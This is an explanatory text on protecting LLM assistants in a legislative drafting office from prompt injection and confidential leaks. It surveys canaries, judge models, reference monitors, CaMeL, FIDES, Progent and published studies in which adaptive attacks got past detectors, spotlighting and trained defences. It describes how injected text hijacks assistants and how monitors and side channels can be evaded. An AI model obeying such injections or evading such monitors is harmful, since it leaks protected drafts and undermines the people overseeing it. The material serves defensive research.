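A canary is a marker that the office plants in confidential material so that software can recognise that material later. It can be a simple random string in a document's footer, which software can find by exact matching. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to hide the marker in the text itself. The first uses characters in existing documents that readers can't see or can't tell apart from the usual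 ones. The second generates decoy documents in which the choice of words encodes the marker. Software with the right key can verify a marker cryptographically, so false alarms are practically impossible.

The check must recover the marker intact. Raz and colleagues look for it when someone uploads the document to an AI service, before any model has processed the text. Once the assistant has summarised the bill in its own words, the marker is probably gone. Normalising the text can also delete markers made of unusual characters, so the software should look for these first. Combining two kinds of marker also takes care, because in one test a bad combination cut the recovery rate after hostile editing from 97% to zero.

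Nobody needs decoys for real work, so a decoy in an output suggests that the assistant has searched where it shouldn't. In a drafting office, however, a colleague might mistake a decoy for a genuine draft, and if the decoy leaked, the legislature would have to explain a bill that no member had requested.

A canary in an output sent to an outsider proves that protected text got out. Alpay and Alpay point out that the absence of canaries doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because a paraphrase contains no marker. Software can quickly verify a leak when given the prompt and the output, but Feng and Stiller show that certifying that no prompt up to a given length causes a leak is co-NP-complete, even for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. No efficient method therefore works for all such models unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Trying every prompt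 is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. However, Feng and Stiller find restricted designs for which certification is feasible.

### A second model as judge

Fingerprints and canaries both fail when text is paraphrased. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy in language models, makes the general point that reworded private content often escapes measures based on overlapping words. A second language model can compare meanings instead of words. *AgentLeak* uses one as the last of three stages, after checks for canaries and patterns, and counts a protected item as leaked if its similarity score reaches 0.72.

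*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) reports that 12 of 200 labelled outputs revealed something useful although an exact-match test had found nothing. One of the 12 contained a code name, but the test had required the full set of protected items. An office could catch some of these misses by matching each item separately, since not all of them involve clever rewording.

To flag "Farmers will pay more for diesel from April" as a leak, the judge needs information about what the tax bill does. The office therefore has to give it the confidential drafts, or at least a summary of each, and keep these up to date. Because this makes the judge another system that holds the secrets, it should have no tools and no way to send anything except its verdict.

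An injection in the output could also hijack the judge, just as one in a submission could hijack a model that screens input. Deep and colleagues recommend adding a judge on top of exact matching but warn that it must run outside the user's influence, or it will fail under the same pressure as other model-based defences. This conflicts with the need to know where content came from. To tell that a summary merely repeats the farming group's letter, the judge would have to read the letter, but doing the same check on the lobbying firm's submission would expose the judge to any injection in it.

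### Links, images and human approval

Software can stop some leaks without judging the content. It can delete images from a reply and turn links into plain text, so that nothing loads and nobody clicks by accident. It could also keep links to a short list of approved sites, known as a destination allow-list. Either method works only if the software recognises every form of text that the clerk's browser or mail program would turn into a link or an image. Removing links is less convenient for the clerk, since submissions often cite web pages that staff want to open. It also does not prevent a leak through an email whose body contains the bill.

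A person can also approve an output before it takes effect. A clerk may know that the sponsor agreed yesterday to share the draft, which a string comparison can't take into account. But approval only works if the clerk sees exactly what the software is about to send, including the full text, any attachments and the real address behind each link. A box that reads "Send summary to the committee list?" shows neither a clause quoted in the summary nor the names on the list. Anyone other than the user who reviews the output must be entitled to read it, because showing it to them would otherwise be a breach.

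### What happens after a hit

In Metere's design, each check can let the text pass, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. A single cancellation overrides everything else, while rewrites and delays from different checks add up. If an enforcing check crashes, the software treats the crash as a cancellation, because otherwise an attacker could leak data by crashing the check.

Blocking is the safest response to a hit but also the most disruptive, because one false alarm can deprive the clerk of a whole morning's summary. Redaction removes only the matching words, which works for a case number. In a sentence about the tax bill, however, the words around the gap may still reveal the policy. Wang and colleagues found that redacting exact strings stopped only some leaks. A gap in the middle of a clause also makes the text useless to a drafter.

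A visible refusal can also reveal information. Deep and colleagues saw attackers learn about a secret from changes in what the model would refuse. This matters more with an insider than with the lobbying firm, which normally sees no response to its email. An insider can ask the assistant a series of questions and note which answers the filter blocks.

Holding an output for review avoids these problems but needs staff time. For example, if a legislature's assistants produce 10,000 outputs a day and ten of them are leaks, a check that detects 90% of leaks catches nine. If it also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless outputs, it produces about 100 false alarms. Staff then receive about 109 alerts a day, and reviewing them at three minutes each takes nearly five and a half hours. Because only nine of the alerts are real, someone who released every flagged output without reading it would be right about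 eleven times out of twelve.

Perfect detection would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, to ten in 110. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 19 alerts, nearly half of them real. *AgentLeak* sets its judge's threshold to keep false alarms below 5%, which would allow up to 500 a day here. Ten leaks a day is also a lot. With one leak a day and the original 1% false alarm rate, fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

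The office can reduce false alarms by checking only outputs addressed to recipients outside the legislature. Suppose these make up 500 of the 10,000 outputs and include all ten leaks. The software would then catch nine of the leaks and raise about five false alarms. However, a draft could reach another member's staff unchecked.

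## What design and proof can guarantee

Detectors can misjudge whether a submission contains an attack, and output checks can misjudge whether an email reveals the tax bill. The office can instead restrict what the assistant can do, so that certain leaks are impossible even if the model follows the lobbying firm's instructions. Designers can sometimes prove that such a restriction holds, but each proof covers only certain actions and relies on assumptions about the office's data and software that may be false.

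### Rules enforced outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues trace this approach to security research of the 1970s. Its central device is the reference monitor, a program outside the model that checks actions against a policy. In the drafting office, it would sit between the model and the tools and either pass on or refuse each tool call the model proposes. The monitor must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify that it works. A second language model acting as judge can't meet the last requirement.

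The policy should follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each task only the access it needs. Summarising the morning's submissions requires only read access to the inbox. If the office runs that job without a connection to the bill store, no submission can make the assistant retrieve the tax bill. This guarantee is easy to provide, but it doesn't help when the clerk wants to know which drafts a submission relates to, because that job needs access to both the inbox and the bill store.

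Biba's 1977 integrity rules rank data and programs by how trustworthy they are. A program that reads lower-ranked data drops to that rank, and no program may write to anything ranked above it. Once the assistant has read a submission, it has the same rank as the outsider who wrote it and may not send email or change a file. It can regain its rank only through endorsement, in which someone trusted, such as the clerk, approves the action.

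Applied strictly, these rules would stop the assistant from sending anything after the first submission of the day. They also protect only against corruption, so an assistant that has read nothing hostile could email the tax bill to the wrong legislator without breaking either rule. Newer designs therefore keep untrusted text away from the part of the assistant that decides what to do, and some also track who may read each piece of data.

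### A planner that never reads the submissions

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the clerk's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

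When the clerk asks for a summary of the latest submission, the privileged model has the controller fetch it. The controller stores the text and returns only a name for it, such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model has the controller display VAR2. An instruction planted in the submission can spoil the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which has the tools. The quarantined model may pass an answer to the privileged model only if the answer is a choice from a fixed set, such as a list of committees, because the controller can verify that it is on the list.

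This division protects the choice of steps but not their details. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to send a document to an address in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model receives only a variable name, so it sends the document to the attacker. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

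Before any untrusted content arrives, CaMeL's planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records which earlier values each new value came from. It also tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those tags against the office's policy before each tool call.

The design also helps with confidentiality because the planning model's provider receives only the clerk's request and never sees the documents. A legislature could rent a powerful model for planning and run a smaller one on its own computers to read the documents.

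### One tool call in the drafting office

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to compare the newest submission with the farm fuel bill and email the comparison to the lawyer drafting the bill. The plan has four steps: fetch the submission, fetch the bill, have the quarantined model compare them, and send the result to the lawyer's address in the staff directory. The interpreter would then hold these values.

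| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Outside | Everyone |
| Tax bill | Bill store | Sponsor, clerk, drafting lawyer |
| Comparison | Outside, bill store | Sponsor, clerk, drafting lawyer |
| Lawyer's address | Staff directory | All staff |

The comparison takes its tags from both documents. Its sources are all of theirs combined, and its permitted readers are only the people who may read both. The interpreter can send the email only if the address comes from a trusted source and every recipient is permitted to read the contents. Both conditions hold, so it sends the email.

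If the submission contains an injection, the quarantined model may write a bad comparison, but it can't search for other bills or add a recipient. If the clerk had asked the assistant to reply to a contact named in the submission, the address would carry an outside tag, and the interpreter would refuse the call or ask the clerk. Even if the clerk approved the address, the call would fail the second test because the contact isn't a permitted reader.

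The second test also catches honest mistakes. If the clerk types another legislator's address, the interpreter blocks the email until the office records the sponsor's consent. The email's wording makes no difference. Fingerprinting would miss the sentence "Farmers will pay more for diesel from April", but if the quarantined model wrote it after reading the bill, the sentence carries the bill's list of permitted readers.

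The exact guarantee is that no text computed from the tax bill goes directly to anyone outside the bill's list of readers through a tool call that the interpreter checks, whatever either model writes. This holds only if:

- the labels on the documents and addresses are correct;
- the clerk's request is genuine and includes no text pasted from outside;
- the policy expresses what the office wants, and the interpreter applies it without error;
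- every route out passes through the interpreter.

### Labels without a fixed plan

Some jobs are hard to plan in full before the assistant has read anything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that lets the planner choose its steps one at a time. FIDES uses information-flow control, so labels travel with the data as the assistant works.

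Nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's input influenced its output, so FIDES gives each output the combined label of everything in the input. This is safe but crude, because one untrusted email in the conversation makes everything after it untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES hides a tool result in a variable whenever showing it would change the conversation's label. The planner can still read trusted fields, such as a date stamped by the mail system.

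An isolated model can answer questions about the hidden text, and the planner can restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. The label records this restriction. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so the office's policy can let it influence the next step.

Costa and colleagues describe two policies. The trust policy allows a consequential call only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The readers policy allows data to go only to its permitted readers. With the readers policy alone, an injection could still choose the assistant's next action, but it couldn't send the tax bill to an outsider. With the trust policy alone, the clerk could deliberately send the bill to someone who isn't a permitted reader. An office with legislative confidentiality rules needs both policies.

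They prove that this tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the office's data, d₁ and d₂, that agree on everything public but contain different bills. Let g be the effect on the data of one particular sequence of actions. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ and d₂ look the same to an outsider, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also look the same.

An outsider who watches the results of that sequence therefore learns nothing about the bills. But the assistant might carry out one sequence when the tax bill exists and another when it doesn't, and explicit secrecy does not prevent the outsider from using that difference to infer whether the bill exists. A stronger property, non-interference, would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially ban every publicly visible action after the assistant had read anything secret.

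The proof also doesn't cover whether the assistant's decisions are sensible. In one banking test, the user asked for a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner treated a large payment as suspicious without opening the hidden subject lines, and changed the password. This broke no policy because the amounts and dates were trusted data.

### Rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules instead of labels. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the call. For the clerk's request, the rules might allow the assistant to read the submission and the bill, and to send email only to the drafting lawyer. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

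A language model writes the first set of rules from the clerk's request, before it has seen any untrusted text. As the assistant works, the model may propose new rules, and by then an injection may have influenced it. Progent therefore passes each proposal to a solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) the set under the proposed rules, the change takes effect automatically only when

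A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so the set of allowed calls can shrink by itself but never grow without approval. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. In their tests, only 6% of proposed changes needed approval. The guarantee means little if the clerk approves everything, or if the office sets the software to approve automatically, as Shi and colleagues did in most of their tests to simulate a careless user.

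An organisation can add fixed rules that no task-specific rule can relax. A legislature could use one to forbid all outside email from any assistant connected to the bill store.

Progent works with existing assistants because it can run as a proxy between the assistant and its tools. But calls to tools built into the assistant bypass the proxy, so the office would have to switch those tools off or install Progent inside the assistant. Narisetty and colleagues observe that Progent also doesn't track where the details of a call came from. A rule that lets the assistant email an acknowledgement to a submitter would let it put the tax bill in the body, unless another rule restricts what the body may contain.

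Protection then depends on how well the office writes its rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes manual policy-writing as error-prone, even with the checking tools that Progent supplies. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested four of their own monitors against 33 variants of harmful calls. A plain list of permitted tools would have let 27 through, simple checks on the details of each call 18, more careful checks six, and permissions tied to the specific task one. All four monitors applied their rules without any model in the decision, so deterministic enforcement does not protect against a badly written rule.

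### Destination allow-lists

A destination allow-list is easier to get right. It can cover email as well as links, and the monitor blocks any attempt to send data to an address that isn't on it. For the drafting office, the list might contain staff addresses and a few official websites.

Such a list fills a gap in the CaMeL example. The quarantined model reads both the hostile submission and the tax bill, so an injection could make it put part of the bill into a link in the comparison. The interpreter would allow the email to the lawyer, and it doesn't control the lawyer's browser when the lawyer clicks the link. Removing links to unlisted sites before the email goes out prevents this leak.

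Willison specifies that the listed sites must also not let an attacker recover data, even from their logs. A site that lets anyone publish pages or read visitor statistics fails this test, even if its owner is reputable.

A fixed list is inconvenient for an office that answers letters from the public. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes software that instead works out the permitted destinations during each task. It accepts an address if the user named it or a tool returned it in a dedicated field, such as an email's sender, but not if the address appears only in free text, such as an email's body. If attackers can write only free text, this lookup refuses every address that an attacker supplied and the user didn't. Separate rules and a judge model can still admit some of the refused addresses so that legitimate work can continue.

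The condition fails in the drafting office because the lobbying firm sends its own submission. Its address is therefore in the sender field, and the software would treat it as a legitimate destination. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that checking destinations cannot stop harmful content from reaching an approved recipient. Only labels that record each draft's permitted readers prevent leaks between members' offices.

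### Where the guarantees stop

The proofs assume that the data is labelled correctly, and Narisetty and colleagues argue that this is where deployments will fail. In a legislature, the hard cases include staff memos that quote submissions, drafts whose permitted readers change with a sponsor's consent, and requests into which a clerk has pasted outside text. Labelling was easier for Costa and colleagues in their tests with the AgentDojo benchmark, because they could mark a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An office has to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear.

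Some proofs also rely on a model's judgement. *APEX* (2026) describes a system that turns the user's request into a fixed contract and checks each action against it. The paper includes a proof that the check rejects every unauthorised action, provided that the contract matches the request, the records of tool results are accurate, and the agent chooses correctly wherever the contract leaves several possibilities open. The last condition is an assumption about a model's behaviour, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

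Information can also leak through the pattern of permitted actions. Suppose the clerk has approved replies to everyone who writes in, and the assistant sends a meeting invitation if the office has a draft on the subject and a standard acknowledgement if not. Both letters are public templates, so a monitor that checks only their labels allows either one. A lobbying firm that writes in about 30 different tax reliefs would learn from the replies which of them have a bill in preparation, without needing an injection. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks of this general type against their system.

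A third gap is false content. An injection could make the quarantined model write that the farming groups support the bill or, in an example from Costa and colleagues, produce an empty summary. The assistant then sends the email that the clerk requested to the right person, so no rule blocks it. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this harm from what their system is meant to prevent. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a model that obeyed every injected instruction still caused some harm in 23.1% of attacks on their strictest monitor, all of it through permitted actions with bad content. They scored the average harm at only 0.69 out of 10, but they graded severity by the tool used and gave any file write a 3. That score may understate the harm to a legislature whose members vote on the basis of a false briefing.

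Some tasks can't be planned without reading the untrusted text. If the clerk tells the assistant to make the changes that a sponsor lists in an email, the email determines the plan. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's email, calendar and file tasks in this category, compared with about 43% of its banking and Slack messaging tasks. Restricting the isolated model's answer to a fixed list of options helps when there are few possible actions, although an injection can still make the model choose the wrong one. Drafting instructions vary too much for such a list. The usual fallback is to ask the clerk to approve each step, but people who have to approve many steps stop reading them.

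### The cost in usefulness

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, according to figures from its developers that Narisetty and colleagues cite. That is one-twelfth fewer tasks. CaMeL also used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

FIDES caused a larger drop in task completion when its developers tested it with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

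| Tasks | Ordinary planner, no policy | Ordinary planner with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The policy reduces the number of tasks an ordinary planner can complete. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovers much of that loss, except in travel, where the policy blocked little. Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names and reading data it didn't need. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Newer models may well narrow the gap further, but they can't remove the loss caused by the policy itself. Many of the banking tasks, for example, required the assistant to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

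Researchers who favour such designs accept this loss openly. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes a paper by 11 of them, whose patterns constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". A drafting office might find that acceptable, because most of its requests probably fall into a few types and it could write a policy for each. Someone would then have to keep those policies up to date, which CaMeL's developers list among its main limitations.

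### Whether layers multiply

An office that can't accept these restrictions everywhere may stack several weaker defences instead. Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks, a trained model 20% and an output check 30%. Multiplying the three rates suggests that only 0.6% of attacks get past all of them (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3). This is correct only if the layers fail independently. In general, for layers A, B and C,

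P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A missed) × P(C misses | A and B missed)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is B's miss rate among the attacks that A missed. Those attacks aren't typical. A submission that presents a leak as office procedure may get past both the detector and the trained model because it reads like honest text. If every attack that gets past the detector also gets past the other two layers, the joint miss rate is 10%, the same as with the detector alone.

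Even a small weakness shared by all three layers can raise the joint miss rate well above the product of their individual rates. If each layer's overall miss rate is unchanged, but 2% of attacks get past all three and the layers fail independently on the rest, the miss rates on the other 98% are about 8.2%, 18.4% and 28.6%. Joint failures on those attacks add only 0.4 percentage points, so the joint miss rate is about 2.4%, four times the product of the overall rates. Tests that report each layer's miss rate separately can't reveal this, so the office would have to test the layers together on the same attacks.

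Repeated tries raise an attacker's chance of success. At 0.6% a try, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. At 2.4% it is about 91%. Like layers of defence, real tries aren't independent, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 showed, because a defence that stops one message tends to stop similar ones. Assuming independence therefore overestimates both the protection that layers provide and the attacker's chance of success over repeated tries, and these errors don't reliably cancel out.

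A reference monitor has no single miss rate to include in this multiplication, so the joint rate has to be worked out separately for each kind of harm. If its assumptions hold, the monitor stops every direct attempt to email the tax bill to someone who isn't a permitted reader, however many times it is tried. It doesn't stop a false sentence in an email to the drafting lawyer, so the office depends entirely on the other layers to prevent that harm.

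Aljumaily and colleagues simulated such a combination. Adding spotlighting and a detector to their strictest monitor cut the success rate of single attacks from about 4% to 0.3%, but lost 4.5% of legitimate tasks. When they assumed a model that obeyed every injection, 23.1% of attacks caused some harm with or without the extra layers. This follows from the assumption, because those layers have no effect on a model that always obeys. The other rates in the simulation are also assumed rather than measured.

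They also simulated human approval with no monitor behind it. Even a reviewer who never tired let through a severe action in 92.6% of attacks by the fully obedient model, because each request had a small chance of being approved and the attacker could keep asking. Their remedy is an approval budget, under which the software refuses all further requests once a session has made a fixed number. With a budget of three, the clerk in the drafting office would review the assistant's first three requests to send something outside, and the software would refuse the fourth automatically.

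## Experiments on input filters, trained models and external policy

Most published results for these defences come from static tests. A poor result in such a test is informative, because a defence that fails against known attacks will also fail against anyone who copies them. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 576 banking scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark, which combined 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four kinds of attack. With no defence, the attacks took control in 82% to 100% of scenarios, depending on the model. Prompt sandwiching, one of six defences in the study, raised the rate on one model by about one percentage point. That increase could be chance, but sandwiching plainly didn't help there.

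Good results are harder to interpret. Besides running simulations, Aljumaily and colleagues tested their defences on two real models, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The assistant had 13 tasks and 12 tools. They tested each defence against 156 attacks on each model, and did not adapt the attacks to the defences. The table gives the results for the larger model, in per cent.

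| Defence | Model proposed the attacker's action | Action took place | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 86 | 99 |
| Warning in the prompt | 55 | 55 | 100 |
| Warning and spotlighting | 42 | 40 | 100 |
| Spotlighting and detector | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Monitor: list of permitted tools | 88 | 67 | 99 |
| Monitor: simple checks on call details | 81 | 21 | 100 |
| Monitor: more careful checks | 81 | 22 | 95 |
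| Monitor: permissions tied to the task | 84 | 8 | 99 |
| Task permissions, spotlighting and detector | 0 | 0 | 100 |

On these figures, spotlighting with a detector, which stopped all 156 attacks, looks better than the strictest monitor, which let 8% through. With no successes in 156 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends to about 2%, but it applies only to further attacks of the same kinds. A lobbying firm that keeps rewording its submission until the detector passes it could succeed more often.

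With the monitor in place, 8% of attacks succeeded. The model proposed the attacker's action in 84% of attacks, so nearly all the protection came from the monitor's rules. Every successful attack was in the same task, where the injection put a false statement into a report that the assistant had permission to write. A better-worded injection could make the model obey more often, but it couldn't change which calls the rules permit.

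On the smaller model, spotlighting with a detector let 10% of attacks through, and the assistant completed 37% of ordinary tasks, down from 50% with no defence. The strictest monitor let 1% through and raised completion to 71%, because it blocked unauthorised actions that the model took by mistake. The researchers work for an Iraqi oil company, a university and a national AI centre. They caution that their results do not cover the most capable models.

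### Attacks adapted to the defence

Nasr and colleagues showed that a good result on a static test can be misleading. In a study that appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, they chose a suitable attack for each of 12 published defences. Ten of the defences address prompt injection, and the other two address jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model produce forbidden content.

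The automated attacks repeatedly generated injections, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to produce better ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the most successful injections. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model on its scores. They also used attacks that calculate changes to an injection from the target model's internals, but found these less reliable. Finally, they held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

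Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and the competition produced 265 working injections against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and without them.

Defensive training did no better. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% on the static test to 96%. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case, but it only had to make the model print a set phrase. That is easier than making an assistant search a bill store and email the result. Most of these attacks imitated text from a higher-ranking source, which is consistent with the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

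The detectors ProtectAI, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor each let through more than 90% of adapted attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%. The attacking program could see each detector's verdict and confidence score. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, and the researchers concluded that a detector could not flag such text without raising many more false alarms.

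The checks that compare a model's behaviour also failed. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about how the defence worked and 95% with full information. Against DataSentinel, the researchers got the model to perform the attacker's task instead of the assigned one with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

Human participants still did better than the automated search. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants succeeded in all of them. The participants' result pools all their attempts, so it doesn't measure any one person's chance of success.

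These results show that a determined attacker can break each defence, but not how often a drafting office would leak a bill. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power, because they consider a defence insecure if it can be broken with a day of computing on rented processors. They also evaluated each defence by itself. They report that combinations of detectors failed too, but they did not test a defence combined with a monitor, an output check and a limit on attempts, which an office might add. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers mostly kept the test that each defence's developers had used.

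Nasr and colleagues have mixed interests in the results. They include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the detectors they broke is a Google product. Five of the researchers also helped develop CaMeL, a rival approach that was not among the 12 defences tested.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about trained models. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Jia and colleagues in which adapted attacks succeeded against SecAlign 88% of the time on one set of tasks and 46% on another. Both figures are far above the near-zero rates in SecAlign's original tests, but the success rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

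### An attacker with a small budget

AutoDojo, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, gives the attacker far less information. A language model writes an injection, is given the number of times it succeeded, and revises the text, for six rounds. The attacker isn't told which defence is in place or what the user has asked for, and the same text has to work across several requests. This is roughly the position of an outsider who can write to the drafting office and see some of the consequences but has no copy of its software.

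The researchers tested ten defences on five models with 389 attacks, drawn from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. Three of the defences are new here. DataFilter is a trained model that deletes injected instructions. DRIFT has a model plan the steps and judge any departure from the plan. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive detail, such as a recipient, comes from untrusted text. The table gives the results, in per cent, for GPT-4o mini, the most vulnerable of the five models.

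| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| Reminder in the prompt | 39.3 | 40.4 | 68.4 |
| Spotlighting (delimiters only) | 51.7 | 46.8 | 59.6 |
| PromptGuard | 54.2 | 49.4 | 63.2 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 | 43.9 |
| ProtectAI | 7.2 | 15.4 | 47.4 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 | 33.4 | 64.9 |
| Progent | 8.2 | 7.7 | 63.2 |
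| DRIFT | 2.6 | 6.4 | 49.1 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.3 |
| ROPE | 6.4 | 4.4 | 59.6 |

The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required it to use new text. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.

On this model, adaptation at least doubled the success rate against ProtectAI, DataFilter and DRIFT, and raised it from zero to 28% against PIGuard. It did not raise the rate against Progent, ROPE or CaMeL. Progent's results were less clear on other models, as adaptation raised the rate from 1.5% to 3.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 2.8% to 4.6% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. These differences are small, and the researchers did not repeat the runs to measure chance variation. The success rate against CaMeL did not exceed 1.8% on any of the five models.

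The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of defence. With no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the fixed attack in 0.3% of cases and the adapted attack in 1.8%. No filter brought the adapted attack's success rate on GPT-4o mini close to 1.8%.

Results against PIGuard depend heavily on the test. Nasr and colleagues got past it in 71% of attempts, while AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 28% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Ma and colleagues doubled the number of rounds to 12, the 28% rose only to 30.8%. When they told the attacking model the detector's scores and why each attempt had failed, the rate fell to 23.4%, largely because the rewritten injections got past the detector more easily but had less effect on the assistant. More information therefore doesn't always help an attacker with few resources, though it evidently helped the much better resourced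 one in the earlier study.

How the clerk words a request also affects the risk. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user's request specified the action and all its details, 31.1% when the assistant had to find some details in a document, and 54.2% when the user told it to do whatever a document said. The last figure comes from only 24 attacks, but it suggests that asking the assistant to summarise a submission is safer than asking it to take whatever steps the submission requests.

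Some of the authors also developed three of the ten defences: PIGuard, DRIFT and ROPE. PIGuard did badly in their tests, so any bias towards their own work did not lead to good results for all three.

### Tests of external policy

CaMeL had a near-perfect record on GPT-4o mini but completed only 26% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67% for the undefended assistant. In the same table, Progent appears to reduce task completion much less. However, Ma and colleagues found that it cut GPT-4o mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7% on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks, while 12.7% of adapted attacks still succeeded. An office could not use an assistant that fails at nearly all its work, even if it blocked every attack. ROPE completed 43.3% of the AgentDyn tasks and let through 2.9% of adapted attacks, but the researchers were testing their own system.

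Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small scale, using Qwen2.5-7B both as the assistant and as the model that writes Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, combined them with every attacker goal and ran the test three times. The average attack success rate fell from 25.8% without Progent to 4.2% with it.

Narisetty and colleagues then wrote an attack for the weakest part of the design, the model that proposes changes to the rules. The injection presented the harmful action as a necessary step that somebody had already approved. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. They suggest that the gentler wording made the assistant less likely to obey, so the low rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Progent's developers had reported success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2% for their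 own adapted attacks, using GPT-4o.

The new attack's results differed between tasks, which the averages don't show. It did worse than the standard attack on Slack tasks (4.2% against 10.8%) but better on banking tasks (3.7% against 1.9%). Narisetty and colleagues dismiss the banking increase as smaller than one standard deviation, but the increase is 1.8 percentage points and the standard deviations they give are 0.7 and 1.3. Three runs are too few to settle whether the increase is real.

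The third suite, which covers email, calendar and file tasks, had no successful attacks even without Progent. In the case the researchers traced, the injection reached the small model, which answered the user's question without following it. The comparison therefore depends on 72 banking attacks and 40 Slack attacks in each run. Progent also reduced task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools based on this approach, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

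This test and AutoDojo attacked external policy less intensively than Nasr and colleagues attacked filters and trained models. The low attack rates for Progent and CaMeL are therefore weaker evidence of security than the high rates for the other defences are of vulnerability. The case for external policy still rests more on its design than on these tests.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested human approval and taint tracking in simulation. Taint tracking marks a session once the assistant has read untrusted text, so that the software can require approval for actions it would otherwise allow. With a model that obeyed every injection, adding these approvals to the strictest monitor reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. It also produced an average of 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task.

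The simulation also estimates harm when the safeguards are incomplete. If taint tracking never marks a session, harm returns to 0.69, because the monitor still works. If a fifth of the policy rules are missing, harm rises to 1.62 with the monitor alone and 0.80 with both the monitor and approvals. These figures depend on an invented reviewer who initially catches 90% of harmful requests and becomes less careful as requests pile up. The researchers' tests on real models contradicted another of their assumptions, that a stronger class of attack always makes a model more likely to obey. In one test, a model obeyed a claim about the document owner's requirements half the time, but obeyed a supposedly stronger urgent notice only 4% of the time.

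### What an attack success rate leaves out

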